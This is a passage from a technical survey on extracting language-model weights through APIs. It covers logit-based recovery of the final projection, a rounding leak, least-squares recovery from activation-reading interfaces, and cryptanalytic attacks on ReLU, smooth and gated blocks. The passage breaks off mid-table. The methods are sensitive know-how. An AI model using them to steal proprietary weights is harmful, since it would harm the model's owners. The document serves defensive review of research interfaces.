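To recover the true weights, the user would still need the matrix *G*, which has 67 million entries in the example model. Normalization lets the user remove about half of the ambiguity, but some is unavoidable because the developer could rotate the whole residual stream without changing any output.

RMSNorm gives every hidden vector the same length, if its learned weights are counted as part of *W*. The hidden vectors therefore all lie on a sphere, and multiplying them by *W* stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. With a hidden dimension of 2, the sphere is a circle. If *W* doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, the logits trace an ellipse twice as wide as it is tall, and a user who sees enough points can measure that stretch. But rotating the circle before stretching it would give the same ellipse, so the angle of rotation remains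 unknown. This reduces the number of unknowns in *G* from four to one. In general, the number falls from *h*² to *h*(*h* − 1)/2, or from 67 million to 34 million for the example model.

To find the ellipsoid, the user first reduces each reply to a vector *x* of length *h*. If the ellipsoid is centred on zero, every such vector satisfies

$$x^\top A\,x = 1$$

for one fixed symmetric matrix *A*. Each reply gives one linear equation in the entries of *A*. There are about *h*²/2 of those entries, so the example model would need about 34 million replies instead of 8,192. Solving the equations by standard methods takes time proportional to *h*⁶, which means that doubling the hidden dimension makes the job 64 times as long. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated it only on Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights.

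In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) recovered the ellipsoid of a model with a million weights and a hidden dimension of 64, and estimated what larger models would require. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting the data would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $151,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a 70-billion-weight model priced like GPT-4 Turbo, it would have cost $16.5 million, and the fitting would have taken thousands of years on their 64 processors. They extrapolated that time from hidden dimensions of 256 and below, so it is very rough. These data costs are for a service that reveals a few log-probabilities per query. A research interface with full logits would remove most of the data cost but would not reduce the fitting time.

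Because the ellipsoid is so hard to find, Finlayson and colleagues propose using it as a signature. Someone who has the ellipsoid can check with little computation whether a list of log-probabilities came from the model, while someone without it has no known practical way to produce a new list that passes. They note that this is much weaker than real cryptography, since the difficulty grows only as a power of the hidden dimension.

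An attacker might also be able to recover the rotation *G*. Developers often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, so each weight can take only a few values, and almost any wrong *G* would produce weights that don't match those values. Carlini and colleagues note that finding the right *G* is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always works, but particular cases could be easier.

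### A leak through rounding

Adding the same number to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities. For example, logits of 9 and 8 give the same probabilities as logits of 8.5 and 7.5. Log-probabilities and token choices should therefore reveal only the differences between logits. A user could not tell *W* from a version with the same vector added to every row from these outputs alone.

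Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed that rounding reveals the offset. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can store 9.54 but rounds 10.04 to 10.0. Two tokens with logits of 9 and 8 have the same probabilities as they would with logits of 8.5 and 7.5, but a user can distinguish the two cases with one query by adding 1 to the first token's logit and 2.04 to the second's. In the first case, the sums are 10 and 10.04, which tie after rounding, and the server returns the first token if it breaks ties in that token's favour. In the second case, the sums are 9.5 and 9.54, so the server returns the second token.

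Computers round in binary, and the gaps between the numbers they can store double at each power of two. Chen and Gong proved that, with standard 32-bit addition, a user can recover two logits exactly in at most 52 queries, including two to select the tokens. The proof assumes that the server always returns the top-scoring token, settles ties by a fixed rule, and gives the same logits when a prompt is repeated. The user must also know roughly the range of the logits. In their tests of Qwen3-0.6B, searching two candidate ranges raised the average to about 119 requests. The search recovered the logits for all 128 prompts on each of three widely used server programs.

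They also extracted the complete final projection of TinyStories-260K, a model with a vocabulary of 512 and a hidden dimension of 64, from token choices alone. With 96 prompts and 1.37 million token choices, they recovered the 512 × 64 matrix up to *G*, with a relative error of about four parts in a million. Finding the offset took only about 260 of the 14,300 choices per prompt. The rest were used to find the differences between logits, which Carlini and colleagues could already recover. The new method therefore makes the older attack more complete but does not reduce the number of token choices it needs.

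Chen and Gong ran these experiments on their own servers. When they changed how many requests the server processed together, some logits shifted in their last digits. Recovery worked at each fixed setting, but the recovered numbers usually differed slightly between settings. A busy commercial service changes that setting constantly, so exact recovery would probably be harder there. The offset is also of little use to someone trying to steal the model, because it doesn't affect the model's probabilities. The result matters more to a reviewer, because it shows that two interfaces with the same mathematical description can leak different amounts. Here the difference came from whether the server subtracted the largest logit before or after adding the bias.

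### Which services still offer these options

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still returning log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. That may no longer hold, because these options vary by model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its main text interface, says newer reasoning models may not support every setting. It also lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older models without built-in reasoning, as scheduled for shutdown in January 2027.

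The best evidence on whether OpenAI's recent models return log-probabilities comes from users. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one user had to give up log-probabilities when moving from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini. Another replied that no reasoning model had returned them since o1-preview. Support seems to have partly returned. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread, users reported getting log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in some tests with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 returned them for the five most likely tokens. Requests to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for more than one token failed, though a later request to GPT-5.4 for 20 succeeded. Requests to other models in the GPT-5 series failed with the message that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

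A user's working code in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* set logit biases on gpt-5-chat-latest but marked log-probabilities as unavailable. Carlini and colleagues' token-only methods need logit biases but not log-probabilities, so they suit this kind of access. OpenAI scheduled the model for shutdown in July 2026.

Some hosting companies offer all of these options. For example, the specification of an inference service from Weights & Biases includes logit bias, log-probabilities and the number of top tokens to return. These options reveal nothing secret about a model whose weights anyone can download. But a developer who serves a secret model with standard server software may enable them without having decided to.

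### Why the recovery stops at the last layer

A user who has recovered the final projection up to *G* can also compute the hidden vector behind every reply, up to the same *G*. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to use those vectors to recover the next layer in the same way, because the layers below the final projection are not linear.

Leaving out attention and the first normalization, the last layer computes

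$$g = \text{norm}\big(x + W_2\,\phi(W_1 x)\big)$$

The user knows *g* but not *x*, which changes with every prompt and depends on all the earlier layers. The user could recover the final projection without knowing its input because it maps a short vector to a much longer one, which makes its outputs detectably redundant. Here *x* and *g* have the same length, and the vectors *g* fill nearly all *h* dimensions. The function φ also prevents the user from writing the stacked vectors as a product of two matrices.

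Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that the outputs don't determine most of the weights below the last layer, so no method could recover them from outputs alone. Khilar's toy model has a hidden dimension of 64 and one feed-forward block of 32 units, so *W*₁ has 32 × 64 = 2,048 entries. The inputs to the block vary in only 8 of the 64 directions, so whatever *W*₁ does to the other 56 never affects an output. That leaves 32 × 56 = 1,792 of its 2,048 degrees of freedom, or 87.5 percent, undetermined. Khilar made large changes to that part of the matrix, and the logits stayed the same to about 14 decimal places. Adding two units that cancel each other out had no effect either, so the outputs don't determine the number of units.

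Khilar leaves a theorem about real models as an open problem. The 87.5 percent follows from the choice of 8 directions out of 64. GPT-2 Small's final hidden vectors use 757 of 768 directions at ordinary precision. If a block's inputs were spread that widely, this freedom would cover only 1.4 percent of the block's first matrix.

A thief would not need the undetermined weights, just as they would not need the embedding rows that no prompt uses. Khilar's argument does not settle whether someone could recover an equivalent set of weights from logits alone. Nobody has published a way to do that for a model of realistic size, despite an open invitation to try for more than two years. This is reassuring, but it does not prove that recovery is impossible.

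Logits carry some information about the lower layers. In a version of the toy model, the hidden vectors spanned 40 dimensions but lay on a curved surface with only about 8, much as a circle is a one-dimensional curve that spans a two-dimensional plane. The singular values alone would have suggested an ordinary layer of width 40. Khilar could measure the surface's dimension from the outputs and so detect a nonlinear layer with a narrow input. This tells the user about the architecture but gives them none of the layer's weights.

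*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves that an efficient algorithm can learn any low-rank language model by querying how chosen beginnings continue, but it doesn't overcome this barrier. Rank here refers to a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation, of any length. The final projection limits the rank of the logits for one next token, which doesn't guarantee that this much larger table has low rank. The algorithm also produces only a functional copy, though with a guarantee of accuracy that ordinary distillation lacks.

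## Interfaces that let researchers read activations

Users who see only logits have never recovered weights below a model's last layer, because they don't know the vectors that enter those lower layers. An interface that returns activations supplies those vectors. From logits alone, a user can recover the final projection *W* only up to the unknown matrix *G*, but a user who also sees the hidden vectors that *W* multiplies can solve for *W* itself.

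### Solving for one matrix

Most of a transformer's weights belong to linear maps, in which a vector *x* of length *n* goes in and the vector *y* = *Wx* comes out. Suppose an interface returns both vectors at many token positions. The user sets the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix *X* and the outputs as the columns of a matrix *Y*:

$$Y = WX$$

If *n* of the inputs are linearly independent, only one matrix *W* satisfies this equation. The user can find it by least squares, which picks the matrix whose predicted outputs have the smallest total squared distance from the returned ones:

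$$\hat{W} = Y X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1}$$

If the map also adds a constant bias, the user appends a 1 to every input and needs one more position. The user recovers the matrix on the server, not a rotated or reordered version, because the interface returns the vectors in the model's own coordinates.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) lists a hidden dimension of 8,192 and a feed-forward width of 28,672 for Llama-3 70B. If the example model has the same widths, a projection from 8,192 numbers to 28,672 contains about 235 million weights, and 8,192 independent positions determine all of them. The replies would take up 604 megabytes, compared with 470 megabytes for the matrix. Solving the equations takes about 4 trillion arithmetic operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

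The model computes the activations of every layer each time it processes a text, so the same 8,192 positions can be used to recover matrices in all 80 layers. In a gated feed-forward block, two matrices map 8,192 numbers to 28,672, which makes 160 such matrices in the whole model, with 37.6 billion weights in total. The block's third matrix maps 28,672 numbers back to 8,192, so recovering it takes 28,672 positions, about the length of a novella.

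The feed-forward matrices hold about 56 billion of the model's 70 billion weights. Those weights take up 113 gigabytes, and a user would need at least 150 gigabytes of replies to recover them. So for this kind of interface, the minimum found by counting bits is close to the amount of data a user would need.

Reading activations also stops errors from building up between layers. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) recovered small networks on microcontrollers from power measurements, one layer at a time. They had to calculate each layer's inputs from the layer recovered before it, so an early mistake could affect every later layer. A user who reads activations gets the inputs of layer 60 from the server, even if their estimate of layer 59 is poor.

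### Comparing the hook points

A linear solve requires both the input and output of the same linear map, and many combinations of hook points don't provide both. A nonlinear fit means training a copy of the layer or block until it reproduces the returned vectors, with no guarantee of finding the right weights. The table assumes exact numbers and inputs that vary in every direction.

| What the user reads | Weights that can be recovered | Method | What stays unknown |
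|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the first layer | Embedding matrix | Copying | Rows of tokens the user never sends |
| Residual stream after every layer | All matrices in each layer | Nonlinear fit | Order of units and heads, scaling, changes within a head |
| Input and output of a feed-forward block | The block's matrices | Nonlinear fit | Order and scaling of units |
| Feed-forward input and the values before the nonlinearity | The first matrix, or the first two in a gated block | Linear solve | The last matrix |
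| The same, plus the block's output | All the block's matrices | Linear solve | Outgoing weights of units that stay at zero |
| Attention input and attention scores | Each head's query–key product | Linear solve | How the product splits into two matrices, and all value and output weights |
| Attention input, queries, keys and values | Query, key and value matrices | Linear solve | The output matrix |

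A user who reads the residual stream before the first layer sees rows of the embedding matrix. The user could copy the example model's whole matrix, about 1.05 billion weights, by sending each of the 128,000 tokens once.

A user who reads the stream after later layers can see what each layer added, but the layer computes that addition using softmax, normalization and φ, so the equations for its weights are not linear. The user would have to fit about 850 million weights per layer. This is still much easier than fitting the whole model from its logits, because the user can fit each layer separately and knows exactly what it should output. If the interface also returns the stream between attention and the feed-forward block, the user can fit those two blocks separately.

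The stream at a single layer reveals much less. The server computes layer 16 before running layer 17, so layer 16's output carries no information about any later layer.

The feed-forward block has a nonlinear function between its matrices, so a user who sees only the block's input and output can't recover the matrices by solving linear equations. A user who fits the block to that data could get its units in a different order or with different scaling, but the copy would still work.

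The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so every head gives it an attention weight of 1, and the attention block multiplies its normalized vector by one fixed matrix, the sum of all the heads' value–output products. A user can solve for this matrix by starting enough texts with different tokens. A server can prevent this by putting the same special token at the start of every text.

**Values before the nonlinearity.** A linear map takes the block's input to these values, so a user who has both can solve for the map, as in the example of 235 million weights. The user can then apply φ to the values to get the last matrix's input, and solve for that matrix too if the interface returns the block's output.

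An interface that returns the values of only some units still reveals those units' weights. Each unit has its own row of 8,192 weights, so returning the values of 100 units would reveal 819,200 weights after 8,192 positions.

Moving the hook point to just after the nonlinearity gives the weights only limited protection. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the user can solve for a unit's weights from the positions where its value is positive. In a gated block, the value is a product of two numbers, so the user needs a nonlinear fit. However, the user can fit each unit separately, with only 16,384 unknowns per unit.

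**Attention scores.** Before softmax, one head's score for tokens *i* and *j* is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\,W_Q W_K^\top\,x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where *x* is a token's normalized vector, written as a row. Each score gives one linear equation in the entries of the product of the query and key matrices. That product has 67 million entries in the example model, and a text of 8,192 tokens gives 33.6 million scores per head, so two such texts could be enough. Rotary position embedding makes the product depend on the distance between the tokens, which adds unknowns but keeps the equations linear.

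Returning attention shares after softmax, instead of the scores before it, changes little, because the logarithm of a share is the score minus a constant that is the same across the row. Neither scores nor shares reveal anything about that layer's value and output matrices. If the interface also returns the attention block's output, a user who knows the shares can in principle solve for the product of each head's value and output matrices, because softmax is the only nonlinear step in the head.

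**Queries, keys and values.** *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) writes the queries, keys and values as the token vectors multiplied by three weight matrices, so a user can recover each matrix by solving a linear system with data from 8,192 positions. If the hook point comes after the rotary embedding, the user can undo the rotation because it depends only on the token's position. The user can also compute the averages that enter the output matrix from the queries, keys and values. If the interface also exposed the block's output, the user could recover the output matrix too.

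A reviewer has to consider combinations of hook points, including those spread over several experiments. One experiment might read the residual stream and another the values before the nonlinearity. A user with access to both could send the same prompts to each and match the activations they return.

### Why real activations are harder to use

On ordinary text, a layer's inputs may vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The user then has to work out some of the weights from very small differences, which rounding can hide.

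Take a linear map with two inputs, one output and weights (4, 2). The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give outputs of 4 and 2, and an error of 0.01 in either output causes an error of 0.01 in one weight. Now suppose the user has only the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), which are nearly the same:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1.01\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\w_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6\\6.02\end{pmatrix}$$

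The exact solution is still (4, 2). But if the second output is returned as 6.03, the solution becomes (3, 3), so an error of 0.01 changes each weight by 1. The input matrix has singular values of about 2 and 0.005. In the worst case, the error in the weights is the error in the outputs divided by the smallest singular value, or about 200 times the output error. Biswas and colleagues prove a similar bound for their attack, in which the possible error in a unit's weight direction grows as the smallest nonzero singular value shrinks.

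The wrong weights (3, 3) work well on inputs like the ones the user collected. For the input (2, 2), the true and wrong weights both give 12. Their outputs differ clearly only on unusual inputs such as (1, −1), where the true weights give 2 and the wrong ones give 0. A user may therefore get many weights wrong and still have a layer that works on ordinary text.

Rounding causes larger errors in the recovered weights in directions where the inputs vary less. Rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changes a number by up to 0.4 percent, and typically by about 0.17 percent. The following estimates assume that the server returns the exact inputs it used and rounds only the outputs. If the inputs varied equally in all 8,192 directions, a user with ten times the minimum number of positions could recover the weights with a typical error of about 0.06 percent, which is less than the rounding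 error in the stored 16-bit weights. In a direction where the inputs varied a thousand times less, the error would be about 60 percent. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of positions, so reducing it to 0.06 percent would take a million times as much text.

There is little evidence on how uneven real activations are. Carlini and colleagues found 11 barely used directions in GPT-2 Small's final vectors and at most one in each of five other models. But detecting that a direction is used is easier than measuring weights along it. Khilar added noise to the logits of a toy model with a hidden dimension of 64. The attack found the right dimension at every noise level, but the error in the recovered projection grew from 0.000003 to 0.036 as the noise rose from 0.0001 to 1. Both studies concern the last layer, and the inputs to middle layers may be more even or less even.

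As with logits, reading activations can't reveal weights that the input text never uses, however much text the user runs, although a working copy doesn't need those weights. Write access to activations would expose many of them, because the user could choose inputs in every direction.

Normalization is a smaller obstacle. The matrices multiply the normalized vector instead of the residual stream, but RMSNorm only divides the stream by its overall size, which the user can compute, and then applies learned weights. The user recovers each matrix with those learned weights multiplied into it, which is enough for a working copy. LayerNorm also removes the stream's component along one direction, but the matrix's weights along that direction never affect the output. An interface that returned only the normalized vectors would reveal less, because without the stream's size the user couldn't subtract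 one layer's stream from the next to find out what the layer added.

### What researchers have shown

Refael and colleagues' system, SLIP, runs a secret model partly on a device that the model's owner doesn't trust. A trusted server keeps the most important part of selected weight matrices, and the device holds the rest. The server's part can be small. In tests on three models, including LLaMA2-7B, removing fewer than ten components from one type of matrix in a single block could raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from around 10 to thousands.

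Before presenting its solution, the paper describes a simpler protocol and explains why it is insecure. The server sends the layer's input to the device, which multiplies it by its part of the matrix and returns the result. The server adds the contribution of the secret part, applies the nonlinear function to the total, and sends the output to the device as the input to the next layer. Whoever controls the device therefore has the full layer's input and output for every query. After enough queries, they can solve for the full matrix and subtract the part they already hold, which leaves the secret part.

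Refael and colleagues make the same least-squares argument without running the attack. The argument assumes a plain stack of layers and a nonlinear function that the attacker can reverse or that has no effect on the values in question. ReLU meets the condition on the nonlinear function only where its output is positive. A transformer's residual stream does not fit these assumptions, because each layer applies several matrices and nonlinear steps before adding its result to the stream. The argument therefore applies to hook points next to a single matrix, but not directly to an interface that returns only the stream.

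SLIP adds fresh random numbers to each vector before sending it, and subtracts their effect from the reply. In *SLIP-SEC*, Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) prove that this protects the secret part of the weights against someone who follows the protocol but tries to learn from the messages, provided that the device's share of the weights doesn't itself reveal too much. A research interface can't use this method, because the masked vectors would look random to researchers too.

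Zanella-Beguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, ran an attack of this kind on text classifiers that consisted of a public language model and one private final layer. The attacker could run the public model to compute the exact vectors entering the private layer. A small number of queries, indistinguishable from legitimate use, then gave a very faithful copy. If the owner had also fine-tuned the public model, the attacker no longer knew the exact inputs and had to combine algebra with training. The experiment supports the idea that knowing a layer's inputs makes the layer easy to recover, but the private layer was far smaller than a block of a large model.

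The attack by Biswas and colleagues is meant to work from predicted labels alone. It searches for inputs at which a unit switches on or off, then uses many such points to work out the direction of the unit's weights. In their experiments, the researchers also used logit gaps and gradients to help find the points, and the true weights of earlier layers to help with deeper ones. They used hidden activations to identify which unit each point belonged to, but not to solve for the weights.

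On one network with 832 hidden units, trained to classify small photographs, the attack accepted weight directions for 807 units after checking candidates against the true weights. But the rebuilt network gave the same label as the original on 58 percent of images, compared with 53 percent for a copy made by distillation. A direction doesn't show which side of the switching point turns the unit on, and the attack got this sign right for only about 54 percent of units, averaged over the layers. It also had to estimate the biases separately. A linear solve from the values before the nonlinearity would give the direction, sign, size and bias together. It would also need far less data than the attack, which used 0.7 to 12 million label requests per run on networks with at most 256 hidden units. The attack's poor result is therefore not evidence that activations are safe to return.

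Saini and colleagues ran the closest test on full-size language models, attacking a different way of protecting a model on an untrusted machine. The machine's owner has the weights, but in a secretly shuffled order. A secure chip shuffles the activations to match and hides them with noise. Generating fresh noise for every step made the first token take 52 times as long, so the designs they studied make all their noise by combining a few stored vectors, ten in the main tests.

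The attacker sends zeros to the chip to learn which directions the noise can take, and removes those directions from later outputs. The attacker then sends vectors with a single 1 to find where each coordinate goes.

| Model | Width of the shuffled vector | Queries per layer | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6 minutes |
| Llama-3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25 minutes |
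| Llama-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 101 minutes |

The times are for a single-threaded program. The reconstructed 8B model scored 82.34 percent on GSM8K, the same as the original. These results show that layer-by-layer linear algebra is practical at the widths of current models. But Saini and colleagues simulated the protection system, chose the input vectors and needed to find only the order of weights they already had. They did not recover unknown weights from activations on ordinary text.

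Nobody appears to have published that test on a full-size language model. One reason may be that NDIF, which returns activations, hosts models whose weights are already public, so its users have no need to recover them. Linear algebra guarantees that the weights can be recovered if the activations are exact and the inputs vary in every direction. With 16-bit activations from ordinary text, the accuracy of the recovered weights is still known only from calculation, but anyone with a public model could measure it by comparing the estimated weights with the real ones.

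## Interfaces that let researchers write activations or run single blocks

A user who can only read activations is limited to the vectors that ordinary text produces. Researchers often want to change activations too, and an interface that lets them supply their own values gives them chosen-input access, meaning they can choose exactly which vector enters a block. They can't do this through a text interface. Cryptographers have used this kind of control since 2020 to recover the weights of small networks.

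Activation patching and activation steering are two common kinds of experiment that change activations. In patching, as *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes it, a researcher runs the model on one prompt but replaces the residual stream at some layer with the values from another prompt. If this restores the other prompt's answer, the layer probably helps produce it. In steering, according to *Steering by Influence* (2026), the researcher adds something to the activations or removes part of them while the model runs.

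The server can run patching without giving users chosen-input access, because it can compute both sets of activations from their prompts. It can also compute many steering vectors this way, as the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions. Users gain chosen-input access when they can upload their own vectors, or scale and add vectors freely. If activations have 8,192 entries, a user who can read 8,192 linearly independent ones and add them in any proportion can build every possible vector of that size.

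Limiting writes to small changes would hinder real research. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used steering vectors much larger than the models' natural activation changes. It also replaced the last token's hidden vector after every remaining block, and the models then chose the target answer on all 64 test prompts in each setting. Replacing the vector after only one block had almost no effect.

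### What choosing the input adds

A user who can write activations can read a single linear map one column at a time. If the user sends a vector with a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere, the interface returns the first column of the matrix. For a map with 8,192 inputs, another 8,191 vectors, each with the 1 in a different place, give the remaining columns. This takes no more data than solving for the matrix from ordinary activations. Because the inputs vary equally in every direction, rounding errors don't grow, and the user can recover weights that ordinary text never uses.

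A user needs little access to recover the final projection *W*. Suppose they can write the vector that enters the final RMSNorm step and read the logits, but can't read any activations. A vector with one nonzero entry still has one nonzero entry after normalization, so the logits are one column of *W*, multiplied by a known constant and a learned normalization weight. For the example model, 8,192 writes recover the whole matrix in the model's own coordinates, without the unknown matrix *G* that a user with only logits can't determine.

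A feed-forward block is harder to recover because it has a nonlinear function between its matrices. If the interface also returns that function's inputs, the user can read off the columns as before. The attacks below are for an interface that returns only the block's output.

### Finding the kinks of a ReLU network

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) compared the problem to breaking a cipher by choosing the messages it encrypts. Their attack uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its output bends only where a unit switches between zero and a positive value.

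Suppose a unit contributes 5·ReLU(2*x*₁ − 4*x*₂) to the output. At the input (2, 1), the expression in brackets is zero, so the unit is about to switch. The user takes a small step from this input, then an equal step from it in the opposite direction, adds the two outputs and subtracts twice the output at the starting point. Units that don't switch cancel out of this sum. Steps of 0.1 in *x*₁ give 1.0 and steps of 0.1 in *x*₂ give 2.0, so the second weight is twice the size of the first. Moving both coordinates together by 0.1 gives 1.0. Weights with the same sign would have given 3.0, so these have opposite signs. The user now knows the unit's weights point along (1, −2) or (−1, 2).

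After recovering every unit in the first layer this way, the attacker can calculate that layer's effect and repeat the attack on the second layer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted a handwritten-digit classifier with about 100,000 weights in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003.

For their attack, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov assumed that the user knew the architecture, could send any numerical input and received the complete output, and that the network used 64-bit arithmetic. A research interface that runs single blocks could easily meet the first three conditions. The attack also needed ReLU, and they wrote that any activation function without straight pieces would prevent it.

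Later work made the attack faster and reduced what the attacker has to see. The kink alone doesn't show on which side of it a unit is active, known as the unit's sign, and the original search for signs took exponential time. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) date the first polynomial-time method for finding signs to 2024 and the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from numerical outputs to 2026.

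In the hard-label setting, the attacker sees only the winning label, such as "dog" or "cat". A 2025 attack appeared to extract a network's weights from these labels in polynomial time. But Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that one unit that is almost always active can block the attack. The attacker has to find inputs that switch the unit on or off, which becomes exponentially harder with depth. Ito and colleagues proposed recovering such a unit's weights through the next layer instead.

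In 2026 the same team extracted trained networks from their output labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, and fewer than 15,000 weights. Ito and colleagues recovered every unit except those that were active on at most 1 percent of inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5 to 100 percent of 100,000 inputs of random noise, not real images. Extraction took about 5 billion queries for the four-layer networks and about 106 billion for the six-layer networks. Nobody could use this method on a language model, because its layers are far larger than 16 units.

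These results suggest that an interface for running single blocks reveals more about the weights than "single blocks" implies. Much of the difficulty of the hard-label attacks comes from the network's depth, but a user who can run any block separately can attack the blocks one at a time. The interface also returns a full vector instead of a label.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, both from September 2026, cover extraction by attackers who don't know the architecture. This case matters less here, since a research user probably already knows the architecture.

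### Measuring the curvature of smooth blocks

Most transformers use smooth functions such as GELU or SiLU rather than ReLU. These functions curve over a range of inputs instead of having kinks, and that curvature also reveals weights. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026), a paper from NIST, the US standards agency, describes an attack based on this curvature.

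Their target is the standard feed-forward block, with two matrices and a function φ between them. The user picks the block's input and sees its output. The curvature of output *r* at an input *x* is its Hessian, the matrix of all its second derivatives:

$$\nabla^2 \text{FF}_r(x) = \sum_j (W_2)_{rj}\;\phi''(w_j^\top x + b_j)\; w_j w_j^\top$$

Here *w_j* is the vector of incoming weights of unit *j*. Each unit adds to the Hessian the matrix *w_j w_j*ᵀ multiplied by a coefficient that differs between outputs and between inputs. Since the matrices depend only on the weights, every Hessian is a linear combination of the same matrices.

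Suppose a block has two inputs and two units, with incoming weights (1, 0) and (1, 1). The ingredients are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the user measures the mixtures *H*₁ = *A* + *B* and *H*₂ = 3*A* + *B*, then *H*₂ − *H*₁ is 2*A*, and 3*H*₁ − *H*₂ is 2*B*. The only combinations of *H*₁ and *H*₂ with rank one, meaning that all their rows are multiples of a single row, are multiples of these two. The user can therefore search for the rank-one combinations without knowing *A* or *B*, and each one reveals the direction of a unit's weights but not their size. It also doesn't reveal their sign, because the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) produce the same matrix.

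The user can't see second derivatives directly but can estimate them from small steps, much as in the ReLU attack. For an input of width *d*, this takes one query at the starting point, two for each coordinate and four for each pair of coordinates:

$$1 + 2d + 4\cdot\frac{d(d-1)}{2} = 2d^2+1$$

Each reply contains every output of the block, so one set of queries gives the Hessians of all the outputs. The user can then combine these Hessians in as many ways as the outputs allow, without more queries.

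Hasan and Vassilev tested the attack on small vision transformers that sort photographs into ten classes. Each feed-forward block had 128 units and an input width of 64, so the measurements took 8,193 queries. They computed 16 mixtures, too few to pick out 128 rank-one matrices reliably one at a time, so they used an optimizer to search for 128 directions that explained all 16 mixtures together.

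Each recovered direction's score is the absolute value of the cosine of its angle to the true direction, so 1 is a perfect match. The average score was 0.92 for GELU, with 87 percent of directions scoring at least 0.90, and 0.94 for SiLU, with 91 percent. The attack also worked on all four blocks of one GELU model. Replacing the estimated second derivatives with exact ones raised the score for a GELU model only from 0.920 to 0.934, so most of the error came from the optimizer.

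Hasan and Vassilev showed by counting unknowns that at least five mixtures are necessary. With four, no direction scored above 0.90, even though the optimizer could still fit the measurements closely. An attacker who gets a good fit may therefore have the wrong weights and no easy way to tell.

A cosine of 0.92 is also far from exact recovery, since it corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees. To get a working block, the researchers kept the recovered directions fixed and fitted everything else to 12,000 natural inputs and the original block's outputs for them. With this substitute in place, the classifier chose the same class as before on 92.8 percent of test images for GELU and 95.0 percent for SiLU. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 and 0.6 percentage points, respectively.

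This test was fairly easy because everything outside that one block still came from the original model. A block fitted to the same 12,000 examples without the recovered directions might also have agreed often with the original. The result supports the claim that curvature exposes the first matrix's approximate directions more strongly than the claim that an attacker could rebuild a whole model this way.

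### Separating the branches of gated blocks

Hasan and Vassilev left gated blocks, which many current language models use, for future work. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, attacked them in the same month. A gated block computes

$$y(x) = W_o\big(\sigma(W_g x)\odot(W_u x)\big)$$

where σ is SiLU or GELU and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each unit has a gate row in *W_g*, a value row in *W_u* and an output column in *W_o*. Asselineau and colleagues had already extended the older attacks to SiLU and GELU in ordinary chains of layers, but their method doesn't cover a product of two branches.

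Shi and Fu first estimate Hessians, as in the NIST attack. A gated unit adds two terms to each Hessian, one that depends only on its gate row and one that mixes the gate and value rows. The first term has rank one, so searching for rank-one matrices gives candidate directions for the gate rows. This step does not determine the gate rows' signs or sizes, or the value and output weights.

To find the rest, the user sends pairs of opposite inputs, *x* and −*x*. Take a unit with one input, a gate weight of 2, a value weight of 3 and an output weight of 1. For inputs of 1 and −1, it outputs about 5.28 and 0.72. With a gate weight of −2, it would output −0.72 and −5.28. Half the difference between the two outputs is 2.28 in both cases, while half the sum is 3 in the first case and −3 in the second. Only the sum therefore reveals the sign of the gate weight.

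Shi and Fu use the differences to find the sizes of the gate rows and the combined value and output weights, then use the sums to find the signs. They separate the gate's size from the other weights by sending very small and very large inputs, because the difference grows with the square of the gate weight for small inputs and in proportion to the gate weight for large ones.

They tried this on blocks from public models. The error in the table is the distance between the true and predicted output vectors, divided by the true vector's length. The first three rows used 64-bit arithmetic, and the last used the 16-bit arithmetic that models commonly run in.

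| Block | Inputs covered | Outputs covered | Median error | Match with the stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
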